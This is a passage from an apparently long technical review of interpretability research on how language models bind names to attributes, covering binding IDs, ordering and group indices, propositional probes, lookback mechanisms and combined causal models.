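One consequence is factorizability, which means a researcher can replace a name or country on its own. If they copy the activations at "Italy", the first country in another text, over those at "France", $\Gamma_A(\text{Italy}, 0)$ replaces $\Gamma_A(\text{France}, 0)$. The tag is still 0, so only the answer for Alice should change.

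The other consequence is position independence. If the activations for France and Thailand swap positions but each keeps its tag, neither answer should change.

### Replacing a name or a country

To test the first prediction, the team ran LLaMA-30B on a base text and a source text, each with two entity-attribute pairs. They copied over the residual stream at every layer for one entity, its attribute, both or neither, and then asked the model about all four people. When they copied a name, they included the token after it, because they found that this token also encodes the entity's tag.

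They held the activations at all other tokens of the base text fixed. Normally, changing the activations at "France" would also change those at every later word, including the words in the sentence about Bob. Here the change affected only the question and answer. The experiment therefore tests how the network stores the pairing once it has processed the text, but not how it builds the pairing.

Holding the other activations fixed also makes the test harder to pass. If the network had stored a summary such as "Alice, France" at the full stop after the first sentence, the swap would have left that summary unchanged, and it would have made "Paris" a more likely answer.

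The results matched the prediction. When the team replaced only the first country, the model gave a high probability to the new country's capital when asked about the first person, and its answer for the second person stayed the same. When they replaced both the first name and the first country, the model answered a question about the new person with the new capital. When asked about the person they had overwritten, it gave roughly equal probabilities to all the candidate answers, as expected if no remaining name matches the question.

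These swaps always replace a first country with another first country, or a second with another second. The network could therefore be pairing names and countries by their positions in the text, without using tags.

### Moving activations without changing them

To test that, the team used a feature of how LLaMA and Pythia models handle position. They apply rotary position embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors by an amount that depends on position. The attention score between a token at position $m$ and an earlier token at position $n$ comes from

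$$(R_m W_Q x_m)^\top (R_n W_K x_n),$$

where $x_m$ and $x_n$ are activations, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices, and $R_m$ and $R_n$ are the rotations. Replacing $R_n$ with the rotation for another position makes later tokens treat $x_n$ as if it were there, while $x_n$ itself stays the same.

The team moved the two names past each other one token at a time until they had swapped positions, then did the same with the countries. Moving the names had almost no effect on the probabilities, and moving the countries had a small effect that grew gradually with distance. If position alone determined the pairing, a full swap would have reversed the answers.

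A country that moves later in the text becomes a more probable answer, whoever the question is about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias, which could arise because rotary embeddings tend to reduce attention to distant tokens. A correction that uses no information about the right pairing recovers the correct answers, so the pairing must still be in the activations. Their reading seems fair, although it means position independence holds only approximately for the countries.

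### Exchanging the tags directly

The experiments so far move a tag together with the name or country it belongs to. For a more direct test, Feng and Steinhardt tried to change the tag alone. They assumed that the network adds it to the content as a separate vector:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

Here $f_E(e)$ and $f_A(a)$ represent the name and the country, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the binding vectors. Nobody can read the binding vectors off separately, because they always come mixed with some content, but the difference between two of them is easy to estimate. For countries, it is

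$$\Delta_A(1) = b_A(1) - b_A(0) \approx \text{average of } \big[ Z_{A_1}(c) - Z_{A_0}(c') \big],$$

where $Z_{A_1}(c)$ is the activation at the second country in one text and $Z_{A_0}(c')$ is the activation at the first country in another. The team averaged over 500 samples. The countries vary at random, so their contributions roughly cancel and leave the difference between the tags. The same calculation for names gives $\Delta_E(1)$.

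To exchange the countries' tags in the example, add $\Delta_A(1)$ at "France" and subtract it at "Thailand":

$$f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(0) + \Delta_A(1) = f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(1),$$
$$f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(1) - \Delta_A(1) = f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(0).$$

Alice still has tag 0, which now belongs to Thailand, so the network should answer "Bangkok" for Alice and "Paris" for Bob. Exchanging the people's tags instead should have the same effect. Exchanging both should restore the original answers, because Alice and France would then share tag 1, and Bob and Thailand would share tag 0.

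The team scored the answers using calibrated accuracy. They subtracted the median log probability for each place in the list to correct for the bias towards later countries, then compared only the answers that fit the text. With two pairs, a network that had lost the information about the pairing would score about 0.5. A score near 0 means that the network gives the other person's city almost every time.

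| Tags exchanged | First person | Second person | First person, random vectors | Second person, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The double exchange is the most persuasive result. If either change had merely damaged the activations, making both should have done more damage, but accuracy returned to at least 0.97. Random vectors of the same length as the real ones did nothing, but they are a weaker control because most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions probably have little effect on any particular answer.

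The method is also less likely than distributed alignment search (DAS) to rely on a direction that the network doesn't normally use, because Feng and Steinhardt took their vectors from averages of ordinary activations, without training on the answers. But $\Delta_A(1)$ could still contain more than a tag, because it would also include anything else that consistently differs between the first and second country, such as a record of which came first.

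### Longer reasoning and three-way pairings

In a harder version of the task, the text says that Elizabeth lives in the capital city of France, and the question adds facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" before asking for Elizabeth's favourite colour. The network has to connect Elizabeth to France, France to Paris, and Paris to tan.

The team used LLaMA-65B for this, which scored 0.73 for the first person and 0.79 for the second with no tags exchanged. A complete reversal would turn these scores into about 0.27 and 0.21. Exchanging the countries' tags gave 0.25 and 0.28, and exchanging the people's tags gave 0.24 and 0.26. Exchanging both brought the scores back to 0.71 and 0.77. So the model can reason from a pairing that the team altered.

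The method also worked when each sentence linked three things, as in "Carol from Italy likes arts". The team held one of the three constant, asked about the second and expected the third as the answer. In all six assignments of these roles, swapping one set of tags lowered accuracy from 1.00 to at most 0.03, and swapping both restored it to at least 0.99.

### Tags form a continuous space

The network might have a fixed stock of separate tags, or it might accept many vectors as tags. To find out, the team took texts with two pairs and subtracted the difference vectors from the second pair, so that both pairs had the same tag. Accuracy fell to chance. They then added a new vector to each pair and checked whether accuracy recovered. (They used LLaMA-13B because this experiment needed so many runs.)

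The new vectors were combinations of two differences estimated from texts with three pairs:

$$v = \eta\, \Delta(1) + \nu\, \Delta(2).$$

Each $\Delta$ here has one part for the name and one for the country, and $\eta$ and $\nu$ can be any numbers, including negative ones. The team fixed the vector for one pair and varied the vector for the other across a grid. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two vectors were close together and was consistently high when they were far apart, even for combinations well outside the triangle formed by the three original tags.

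The network therefore seems to need tags that are far enough apart, but not those particular three. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that some attention heads compare tags, since attention scores could measure how similar two vectors are, but they didn't look for these heads. A follow-up, *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024), identified a subspace where a name and its own attribute are similar, and used it to read pairings such as Greg and "nurse" from activations.

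Linear probes and sparse autoencoders might miss a space like this, because they are used to find directions with a consistent meaning. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that the only known structure in the space is distance. A tag could be almost any vector in it as long as the other tags are far away, so it need not correspond to any recognisable concept.

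### Larger models and other tasks

Feng and Steinhardt repeated the tag exchange with three pairs in Pythia and LLaMA models of various sizes. They moved the tags in a cycle, so that the first person received the second person's tag, the second received the third's, and the third received the first's. The answers followed the cycle more reliably in larger models, and every sufficiently large model in both families showed the effect. Some of the improvement with size may reflect better performance on the task itself, since a model that can't answer the original questions is unlikely to give the shifted answers either.

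They also tested whether tags from one task work in another. In the capitals task with three pairs, they removed the differences between tags, which lowered accuracy to about chance, and then added the differences from another task.

| Source of the tag differences | Form of the text | Accuracy on capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Alice lives in the capital city of France | 0.88 |
| Parallel | Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively | 0.87 |
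| Fruits | Alice likes eating the apple | 0.80 |
| Shapes | The square is green | 0.71 |
| Biographies | A short biography of each person | 0.47 |
| Zero vectors | – | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | – | 0.31 |

Chance is 0.33, and 0.88 is effectively the ceiling, because it comes from removing the capitals differences and putting the same ones back. Differences from the parallel task nearly reach it, although that task's text lists all the people before any of the countries, so the tags don't depend on each pair having its own sentence. Differences from the shapes task recover about two thirds of the gap between chance and the ceiling, even though its entities are colours and its attributes are shapes.

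On the biographies, the method recovers only about a quarter of the gap. A biography is usually a whole sentence, so its activations are spread over many tokens, and the method changes them at only one. For the same reason, replacing a biography's first token didn't carry the biography over to another text, while replacing names still worked. The biographies are the closest of these tasks to natural writing. The other texts are short templates with one-word attributes, so it is unclear how well the account describes ordinary prose.

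### A task with direct binding

Feng and Steinhardt found one task where the network stores the pairing differently. The prompt gives two lettered options before a film review, and the network has to answer with the letter that matches the review's sentiment. LLaMA-30B couldn't do this, so they used Tulu-13B, a model further trained to follow instructions.

In the base prompt, C stood for "Negative" and A for "Positive", and the source prompt swapped the letters. The team copied the model's activations at the end of each option line from the source into the base. Copying just those at the last piece of the word and the white space after it almost completely reversed the answers, although these tokens were the same in both prompts.

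If the model used binding IDs, nothing should change here. Both prompts list "Negative" first and "Positive" second, so each word should have the same content and tag in both. The activations at the end of "Negative" must instead contain the letter that goes with it. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding, which the capitals experiments ruled out for names and countries.

It is unclear why the two tasks differ, since in both, the two items of a pair appear on the same line or in the same sentence, and the network could copy the earlier item to the later one. The tasks were also tested on different networks. Tulu-13B is smaller than LLaMA-30B and was trained differently, so the result doesn't show that a single network switches between the two methods.

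### Where do the tags come from?

Feng and Steinhardt held most of the text's activations fixed, so they couldn't see how LLaMA creates the tags. They didn't trace which heads or MLPs write the tags, or which ones use them to find an answer.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked what leads a network to learn tags. They trained small networks from scratch on sequences structured like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". The training data used arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so a network couldn't do the task by memorising which tokens go together.

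They then changed the tag at the final token, where the sequence repeats one of the names. For a question about the first pair, they subtracted the average activation for such questions and added the average for questions about the second pair. They estimated these averages on half of the entities and tested them on the other half. A flip means the network gives the other pair's attribute.

The flip rate was 100% both in a transformer with the architecture of GPT-2 small and in a network made only of MLP layers, which has no attention and receives the whole sequence at once. The variety of the training data mattered more than the architecture. The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and at or near 100% with larger vocabularies. It fell to 44% when each token appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute in training and the test reversed these roles.

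So networks can learn something like a binding ID without attention, and varied data encourages them to. But these networks learned a single task with five-token inputs, and each pair always occupied the same two positions. What Li and Webb call a binding ID could just record whether a pair came first or second. The study also doesn't show how much of this applies to a large model trained on ordinary text.

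### Do the two properties prove that the network uses binding IDs?

In an appendix, Feng and Steinhardt argue informally that factorizability and position independence together imply their mechanism. Factorizability supplies the binding functions. For example, $\Gamma_E(\text{Alice}, 1)$ can be obtained by copying the activations at "Alice" from any text where Alice is the second person, and in the experiments, such copies also worked in other texts.

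Exchanging the positions of two names' activations shows that the network pairs activations by tag, whatever their position. In a text where Bob comes first and lives in the capital of France, and Alice comes second and lives in the capital of Thailand, Alice and Thailand both have tag 1. After the exchange, Alice comes first but keeps tag 1. The answers don't change, because of position independence, so Alice still goes with Thailand.

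This reasoning is sound if both properties hold exactly and several substitutions can be combined without interfering with each other. The experiments support these conditions only on average and for short lists, and moving the countries did have a small effect. Feng and Steinhardt define the mechanism by how the network answers after such substitutions, so the argument mostly restates the two properties and doesn't establish what the tag is.

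In the capitals texts, "tag 1", "second in the list" and "originally at the later position" always coincide. The position experiment doesn't separate them, because it changes only where later tokens find an activation. LLaMA had already computed that activation at its original place in the text and could have recorded that place in it. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, similarly point out that when each entity has one attribute, a binding ID and a place in the order are interchangeable.

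Wattenberg and Viégas compare two ways software connects pieces of data. A pointer stored with one piece gives the location of the other, while a shared identifier is a label that appears on both. The position experiment is evidence against a pointer to a token's current position, but the model could still use the pair's place in the list, or group index, as a shared identifier.

The experiments with artificial tags are better evidence that the network compares labels. The network still distinguished pairs when they had tags that no pair in the original texts had, which would be surprising if it could only look up "the first pair" or "the second pair". But a group index stored along a continuous scale might also allow this.

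Lists of two or three pairs are also a poor test of a group index, because nearly every pair is first or last. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that lookup by group index becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists.

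## Does the binding ID account hold for longer lists?

The word "position" has two meanings in this research. When Feng and Steinhardt described binding as independent of position, they meant token position. Later papers call a mechanism positional if it uses the group index, for example by looking up the second pair in the list. A binding ID can be positional in the later sense but not in the earlier one, because a tag that means "second pair" would stay with Thailand even if a researcher moved Thailand to a different token position.

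Later experiments suggest that the tags are mostly a group index of this kind. Where the index becomes unreliable, models rely more on two other signals, one of which conflicts with part of the original account.

### The tags follow the order of the list

In 2024, Dai and colleagues studied lists of seven objects in seven boxes, beginning "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and ending with a phrase to complete, "Box Z contains the". They took Llama-2-7B's activations at the box's letter in the final phrase and looked for the directions in which these activations varied most. In middle layers such as layer 8, the activations lay along one direction in the order the boxes had appeared. They call this order the ordering ID.

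They then moved the activation for the first box along that direction without changing the text. In one example, the boxes held coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. One step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", two steps gave "map", and six gave "meat".

Boxes later in the order normally also have later token positions, so the team had to separate the effect of order from that of position. They put filler such as "I will find out that" before the list, which shifts every token but leaves the order unchanged. An activation's place along the direction correlated strongly with the order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. They also repeated a fixed sentence about one box until boxes from different places in the order had the same token position, and the activations still lined up by order.

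The same ordering appeared when the text mentioned an object and a box together without saying that one was in the other, so the direction records order and doesn't by itself show that the text connects the two. Dai and colleagues examined only the tokens in the final phrase, so they couldn't say how the order gets into the tokens of the list.

### Reading the pairings from the activations

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* looked for the directions that carry the tags in Tulu-2-13B, using texts like "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." The team first erased the difference between the two tags by moving both to their midpoint, which leaves the model guessing between the countries. They then considered a small change $x$ to Alice's activations (and $-x$ to Bob's), together with a change $y$ to those of Laos (and $-y$ to those of Peru). If $F(x,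 y)$ is the average probability of the right answer, it starts at about 0.5 and rises when $x$ and $y$ work as a matching pair of tags. The matrix of second derivatives

$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x, y)$$

therefore shows which directions at the names match which directions at the countries.

The 50 strongest of 5,120 directions were enough to exchange the tags of two names while leaving the names in place. They also worked in texts with three pairs, although the team found them using texts with only two. Distributed alignment search (DAS), trained on the same two-pair texts, found directions that exchanged the first two tags but not the second and third, so an alignment can fit its training cases well and still miss part of the variable.

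The team used the 50 directions to build propositional probes, which read whole facts from activations. Small classifiers first detect the names, countries, foods and occupations in the text. The probe then matches each country, food or occupation to the name with the most similar activations along the binding directions. For texts with three facts about each of two people, the probes recovered all six facts 97% of the time when the text followed a template, 55% when GPT-3.5 had rewritten it as a story, and 26% when the story was also in Spanish. Some of these errors come from the classifiers rather than the binding. In the Spanish stories, for example, the food classifier found the right set of foods only 58% of the time.

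The probes were most useful when the model's answers were wrong, because they showed that the model had still stored the right pairings. When "Always answer the opposite." was added to the template texts, the share of texts with every question answered correctly fell from 100% to 7%, but the probes still recovered all the facts in 98% of texts.

With three pairs, however, the similarity measure didn't clearly separate the second name from the third. The team suggests the method may be too noisy for more than two people.

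### How a tag leads to an answer

Feng and Steinhardt left open how a model finds the attribute with the matching tag. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced the steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one test story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does, and the model must say what Carla believes the cup contains.

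One proposed mechanism is the lookback, in which the model copies one piece of information to two places. The model stores one copy, the address, at an earlier token alongside some content, the payload. It stores the other copy, the pointer, at a later token. An attention head at the later token compares the pointer with the addresses at earlier tokens and retrieves the payload stored with the matching address.

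The model needs two lookbacks to answer the question. At "coffee", it stores the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup as an address, with the drink's ordering ID as the payload. The question supplies pointers to Carla and the cup, so the first lookback retrieves the drink's ordering ID, "second drink". The second lookback uses that ID as a pointer and retrieves the word "coffee".

The main test used a source story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. The team copied the activations at the final token from that story into the original one. When they copied activations after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if the final token already held the word. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At those layers, the final token must have held a pointer to the first drink, which is tea in the source story but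 beer in the original. A model that looked up the drink by Carla's name would have kept answering "coffee".

Two more interventions located the earlier steps. In layers 33 to 38, exchanging the activations at the two drinks, using a source with the sentences in reverse order, changed the answer to the other drink. Replacing the activations at the characters and containers while holding those at the drinks fixed had the same effect in layers 20 to 34. The order of these layers fits the proposal that IDs form at the names, move to the drinks, and later guide the search from the final token.

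This account is much fuller than the original binding ID account, and it explains the "beer" answers very well. But each experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model answers correctly, and every story had only two characters and two containers.

### Three ways to look up an answer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested three causal models on longer lists, each with one intermediate variable. The positional model stores the group index of the pair being asked about and returns the answer at that position in the list. The lexical model stores the word in the question, such as a person's name, and returns whatever the text pairs with that word. The reflexive model stores a pointer to the answer itself and returns that word if it appears in the text.

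On an ordinary question, all three give the same answer. To separate them, the team designed pairs of texts like these:

| Place in the list | Base text | Source text |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
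| Answer | tea | pie |

They copied the final token's activations from the source into the base, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. In the source, the positional variable is 2, the lexical variable is "Ann", and the reflexive variable points to "pie". In the base text, the positional model therefore predicts "jam", which the second person loves, the lexical model predicts "ale", which Ann loves, and the reflexive model predicts "pie" itself. If the swap has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

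A transformer needs the reflexive model for some questions because a token can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the activations at "Tim" can't include anything about tea, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name that has "tea" stored beside it. Instead, while reading the list, it can copy a pointer to "Tim" into the activations at "tea". When "tea" appears in the question, the model retrieves this pointer and follows it back to "Tim".

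### What happens with 20 groups

The team tested lists of up to 20 groups. Some groups were pairs, such as an object and a box, and others had three parts, such as a person, a style of music and an instrument. They ran nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks. They ran two of them, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, on all ten tasks.

When the swapped-in index pointed to the first or last group in a list of 20, the answer nearly always followed the positional model. When it pointed to a middle group, the positional model predicted only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers, and the lexical and reflexive models predicted many of the others. Most of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one the index pointed to, as if the positional signal were only approximate. The other language models showed the same pattern, though larger models in the Qwen family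 had a stronger positional signal.

How much the model relies on each of the other two signals depends on the answer's position within its group. It relies more on the reflexive signal when the answer comes first, as in "Who loves tea?", and more on the lexical signal when the answer comes last. When the answer is in the middle of a group of three, the model uses both.

The 20% figure comes from swaps that deliberately make the signals point to different groups. In a normal text they all point to the same group, so the figure doesn't mean that Gemma gets 80% of ordinary questions about the middle wrong. When the team arranged swaps in which the group index and one of the other signals pointed to the same group, the model consistently gave that group's answer.

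### Are the other two signals real?

In the example above, "pie" is the right answer to the source question, so a swap that produces "pie" may have copied the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. The team checked this by replacing "pie" in the source with a word missing from the base, such as "cod". At the layer used in the main experiment, the model did not answer "cod", because the base text contained no "cod" to point to. One layer later, the same swap did produce "cod", so the model can name foods that aren't in the text. The earlier activations must therefore have held a pointer.

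Blocking attention showed that the lexical and reflexive signals also reach the question by different routes. For questions that rely on the reflexive signal, Gemma-2-2B has to read the pointer from the list. Accuracy fell to 6% when the question's key word was blocked from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it in layers 8 to 12. For questions where the lexical signal contributes, the key word already contains the name or object to look for, so accuracy was still 90% when attention from the key word to every item in the list was blocked in every layer.

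The lexical signal also appears in the list itself. Suppose the base text puts a pen in box A and a ball in box Q and asks where the ball is. The source text keeps the boxes in the same order but exchanges their contents. Copying the activations at "A" and "Q" from the source changes neither the letters nor their places in the list, but it moves the answer from Q to A if the activations at each letter also identify the object in that box. These swaps succeeded about as often as the lexical swaps at the final token.

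This result conflicts with the original account, which requires the activations at an attribute to contain no usable copy of its entity. Any such copy had little effect when LLaMA-30B was tested on texts with two countries. Replacing a country would probably change the answer less reliably in the middle of a list of 20, where the index is weaker and the copied name matters more.

### One model from three signals

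Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three causal models into one that predicts the network's whole distribution over the possible answers. Suppose a swap makes the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. The combined model gives the candidate answer in group $i$ the score

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, \mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

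The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so the positional signal also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. The other two terms each raise the score of a single group, by an amount that depends on its place in the list. If the three signals point to groups 6, 10 and 14, the scores form a broad hump around 6 with narrow spikes at 10 and 14. The width of the hump also depends on the place in the list:

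$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha \left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\, \frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma,$$

where $n$ is the number of groups. The weights and the numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to data. For a list of 20, that makes 44 adjustable numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, the fitted curve is narrow at the start of the list, widens in the middle and narrows again towards the end.

To get the data, the team ran 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ and averaged the resulting probabilities. They fitted the model on 70% of the combinations and split the rest between validation and testing. The measure of fit is the Jensen-Shannon similarity,

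$$\mathrm{JSS}(p, q) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q),$$

where $p$ is the network's distribution, $q$ is the prediction, and KL is the same measure of distance as in the work on copy suppression, here with logarithms in base 2. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions with nothing in common score 0. The table gives the scores for Gemma-2-2B on the music task, according to where the answer sits in its group of three.

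| Version of the model | Answer first | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, but the index picks out one exact group | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred positional signal only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact positional signal only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
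| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper's headline figure of 95% agreement comes from the average of about 0.95 in the first row. It measures how similar two distributions are, so it doesn't mean the model predicts 95% of individual answers. Averaging over 150 swaps also removes most of the variation between texts.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare the full model with the exact positional one, which they treat as the prevailing view. The exact version scores worse than spreading the probability evenly, partly because it puts all of its probability on one group. If the network gives that group a probability of 20%, the score is only 0.39, however the other 80% is spread. A fairer comparison is the version with only a blurred positional signal, which scores between 0.69 and 0.84. So the lexical and reflexive signals add a good deal, but less than they appear to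 when the full model is compared with the exact positional one. They add even less in Qwen2.5-7B, where the blurred positional signal alone scores 0.78 to 0.86 on the same task and the full model scores 0.92 to 0.94.

The rows that omit one signal agree with the swap results. Removing the lexical signal barely matters when the answer comes first in its group, and removing the reflexive signal barely matters when the answer comes last. The team also saw interactions that the equation leaves out. For example, the lexical signal has more effect when it points near the group that the index picks out, and less when it points near the one the reflexive signal picks out. But replacing the bell curve with the network's own average response to each index raised the scores only to between 0.96 and 0.98, so a better positional curve could improve them only slightly.

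### Longer and more varied text

The lists so far have no text between groups. The team lengthened the inputs to as many as about 10,000 tokens by inserting filler sentences, such as "this is a known fact", between groups. Gemma-2-2B's mix of signals stayed much the same at first, even when the filler made the text ten times longer.

With more filler, the lexical signal weakened and the model relied slightly more on the index, which was also becoming less precise. At 10,000 tokens, the index was almost useless for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long inputs (the "lost in the middle" effect), but they didn't test that link directly. The filler also contains nothing the model needs to track, so it is much easier to ignore than most real text.

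Changing the wording mattered less. The team wrote 12 ways to express each group, such as "was left in box" and "ended up in box", and chose one at random for each group. The pattern of results stayed the same.

### Why short lists hid the problem

The positional signal is strongest at the ends of a list, so it can explain nearly everything when there are only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated their swaps with every list length from 3 to 20 and found that the signal became steadily less reliable in the middle as the list grew. To check whether longer text alone caused this, they padded the shorter lists with filler to match the length of a 20-group list. The results were close to those for the unpadded lists, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens.

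The experiments by Feng and Steinhardt and by Prakash and colleagues also had almost no chance of finding the reflexive signal, because they asked only about the last item in each group, such as the country or the drink. The signal has little influence on the answers to these questions.

In the seven-box study, Dai and colleagues print three examples of moving an activation step by step through a list. In two of them, three steps should have given the fourth object, exactly in the middle, but the model repeated the third. Dai and colleagues explain that each ordering ID covers a range along the direction, so a step can stay within the same range or skip the next one. Three examples prove little, but a blurred index would cause this kind of error.

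Feng and Steinhardt had also found that a model confuses tags that are close together. This fits the results Gur-Arieh and colleagues got when they trained probes to identify a group's place in the list from its activations. The first and last groups were easy to tell apart, but the middle ones overlapped, and more so in longer lists. The tags may therefore work much the same way in long lists, but be too close together.

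### Entities with several attributes

A single index isn't enough if the text gives several facts about each person. For example, a text might say that Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, and that Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. An index that means "second person" can't distinguish Austin from Berlin.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui found two indices in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, one for the person and one for the relation (*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, 2026). Along two directions in layer 15, the activations at the cities form a grid, with a cell for each combination of person and relation. They moved the activation at "Berlin" to different points on the grid and asked the model to complete the comparison "Sean to Perm, Jose to". The logit for "Berlin" was highest when the activation was in the cell for the second person and second relation,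 and fell as the activation moved away from that cell.

Relations with similar meanings had similar places on the grid, so the relation index doesn't depend only on order. The team chose the comparison format to stop the models from answering by matching words between the question and the text. This makes the evidence for the grid cleaner, but the experiment doesn't show how much the models would use the grid if they could also match words. The paper leaves open how the grid interacts with other mechanisms.

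These texts also describe arrangements that never change. When objects move between boxes, a model has to update its pairings. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that probes found no consistent record of all the boxes' contents at the final token in Llama-3.1-70B.

### When do networks learn to use tags?

Besides the two-pair binding task, Li and Webb trained small networks on a task with two rules, ABA and ABB. The network sees three arbitrary tokens that follow one of the rules, then the first two tokens of a new example, and must predict the third token using the same rule.

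To test whether the network represents the rule separately from the tokens, they swapped average activations at the third token, as they had for the tags in the binding task. A flip here means the network gives the other rule's answer.

| What the team varied | Less varied training data | Flip rate | More varied training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
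| Number of different tokens | 50 | 0% | 500 | near 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens that always have the same role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

The networks with 200 examples hadn't learned the task, so their low flip rate is expected. The result with two rules and 100 tokens is more informative, because those networks completed new examples correctly but had a flip rate of only 5%, so they were getting the right answers another way. When Li and Webb continued training with 50 or 100 tokens long after the networks had learned the task, the flip rate eventually rose sharply.

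Restricting every token to one role did more harm in this task than in the binding task, where the flip rate was still 44%.

Li and Webb also looked for the heads that carry the tag in the binding task. They used two inputs that listed the same pairs in reverse order. Both asked about the same entity and so had the same right answer. They copied the output of one head at a time, at the final token, from one input to the other. Two heads in the first layer had the largest effect, pushing the network towards the other pair's attribute. The entity in question differed only in its place in the list, so these heads must have carried that place. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' terms, this is a positional mechanism, though group index and token position always coincided in these inputs.

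With only two pairs, there was little pressure on the networks to learn anything beyond the index. Training them on lists of 20 would show whether the lexical and reflexive signals develop only once the index becomes unreliable.

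## Can a partly correct causal model be repaired?

Zhang and colleagues repaired the two-name circuit by searching GPT-2 for heads that would reproduce its mistakes. A causal model is harder to repair because there is no fixed list of variables to search through. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether a causal model for which 70% of swaps succeed is mostly right or a completely misleading description of the network.

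The earlier hypothesis was that a network stores $a + b$ at a certain location before adding $c$. An IIA of 0.7 could mean that the variable is wrong, and the location stores something else that often leads to the same answer. The variable could also be right for only some inputs, because the network adds the numbers in a different order for the rest. Or the location could store $a + b$ for every input, but the search found directions that capture only part of it.

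These problems need different repairs, and the average score can't distinguish them. Looking at which swaps fail is more informative. For example, if the variable fits only some inputs, swaps should succeed mainly when both the base and the source are inputs it fits. An IIA of 0.7 would then mean that the variable fits about 84% of inputs, since $0.84^2 \approx 0.7$.

### Different variables for different inputs

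Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and it answered all 1,000 possible inputs correctly. They wrote seven causal models, each with one intermediate variable: one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. They used DAS to look for each variable in 256 directions of the residual stream, taken across all tokens at once.

Up to layer 4, they could find each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, every variable except the total had a middling IIA. Among the partial sums, $a + b$ had the highest IIA, probably because GPT-2 can use $a$ when it processes $b$, but can't yet use $c$.

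The total had a perfect IIA at every layer, even the early ones where GPT-2 hadn't yet added the numbers. At those layers, the directions can encode all three numbers, and swapping all three gives the source's answer. The team calls this the trivial model because it fits perfectly without explaining anything. The score for $a + b$ has the same weakness as the scores for Alpaca's boundary checks, since the directions could encode $a$ and $b$ separately instead of their sum.

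The team took the middling scores as evidence that GPT-2 is at different stages of the addition for different inputs. They therefore defined a way to combine causal models $M^1, \ldots, M^k$ that have the same inputs and outputs but different intermediate variables. The researcher divides the inputs into groups $\Delta_1, \ldots, \Delta_k$, one for each model. An intermediate variable $V$ that belongs to model $M^j$ then has the value

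$$V(x) = \begin{cases} F_V^{\,j}(x) & \text{if } x \in \Delta_j, \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

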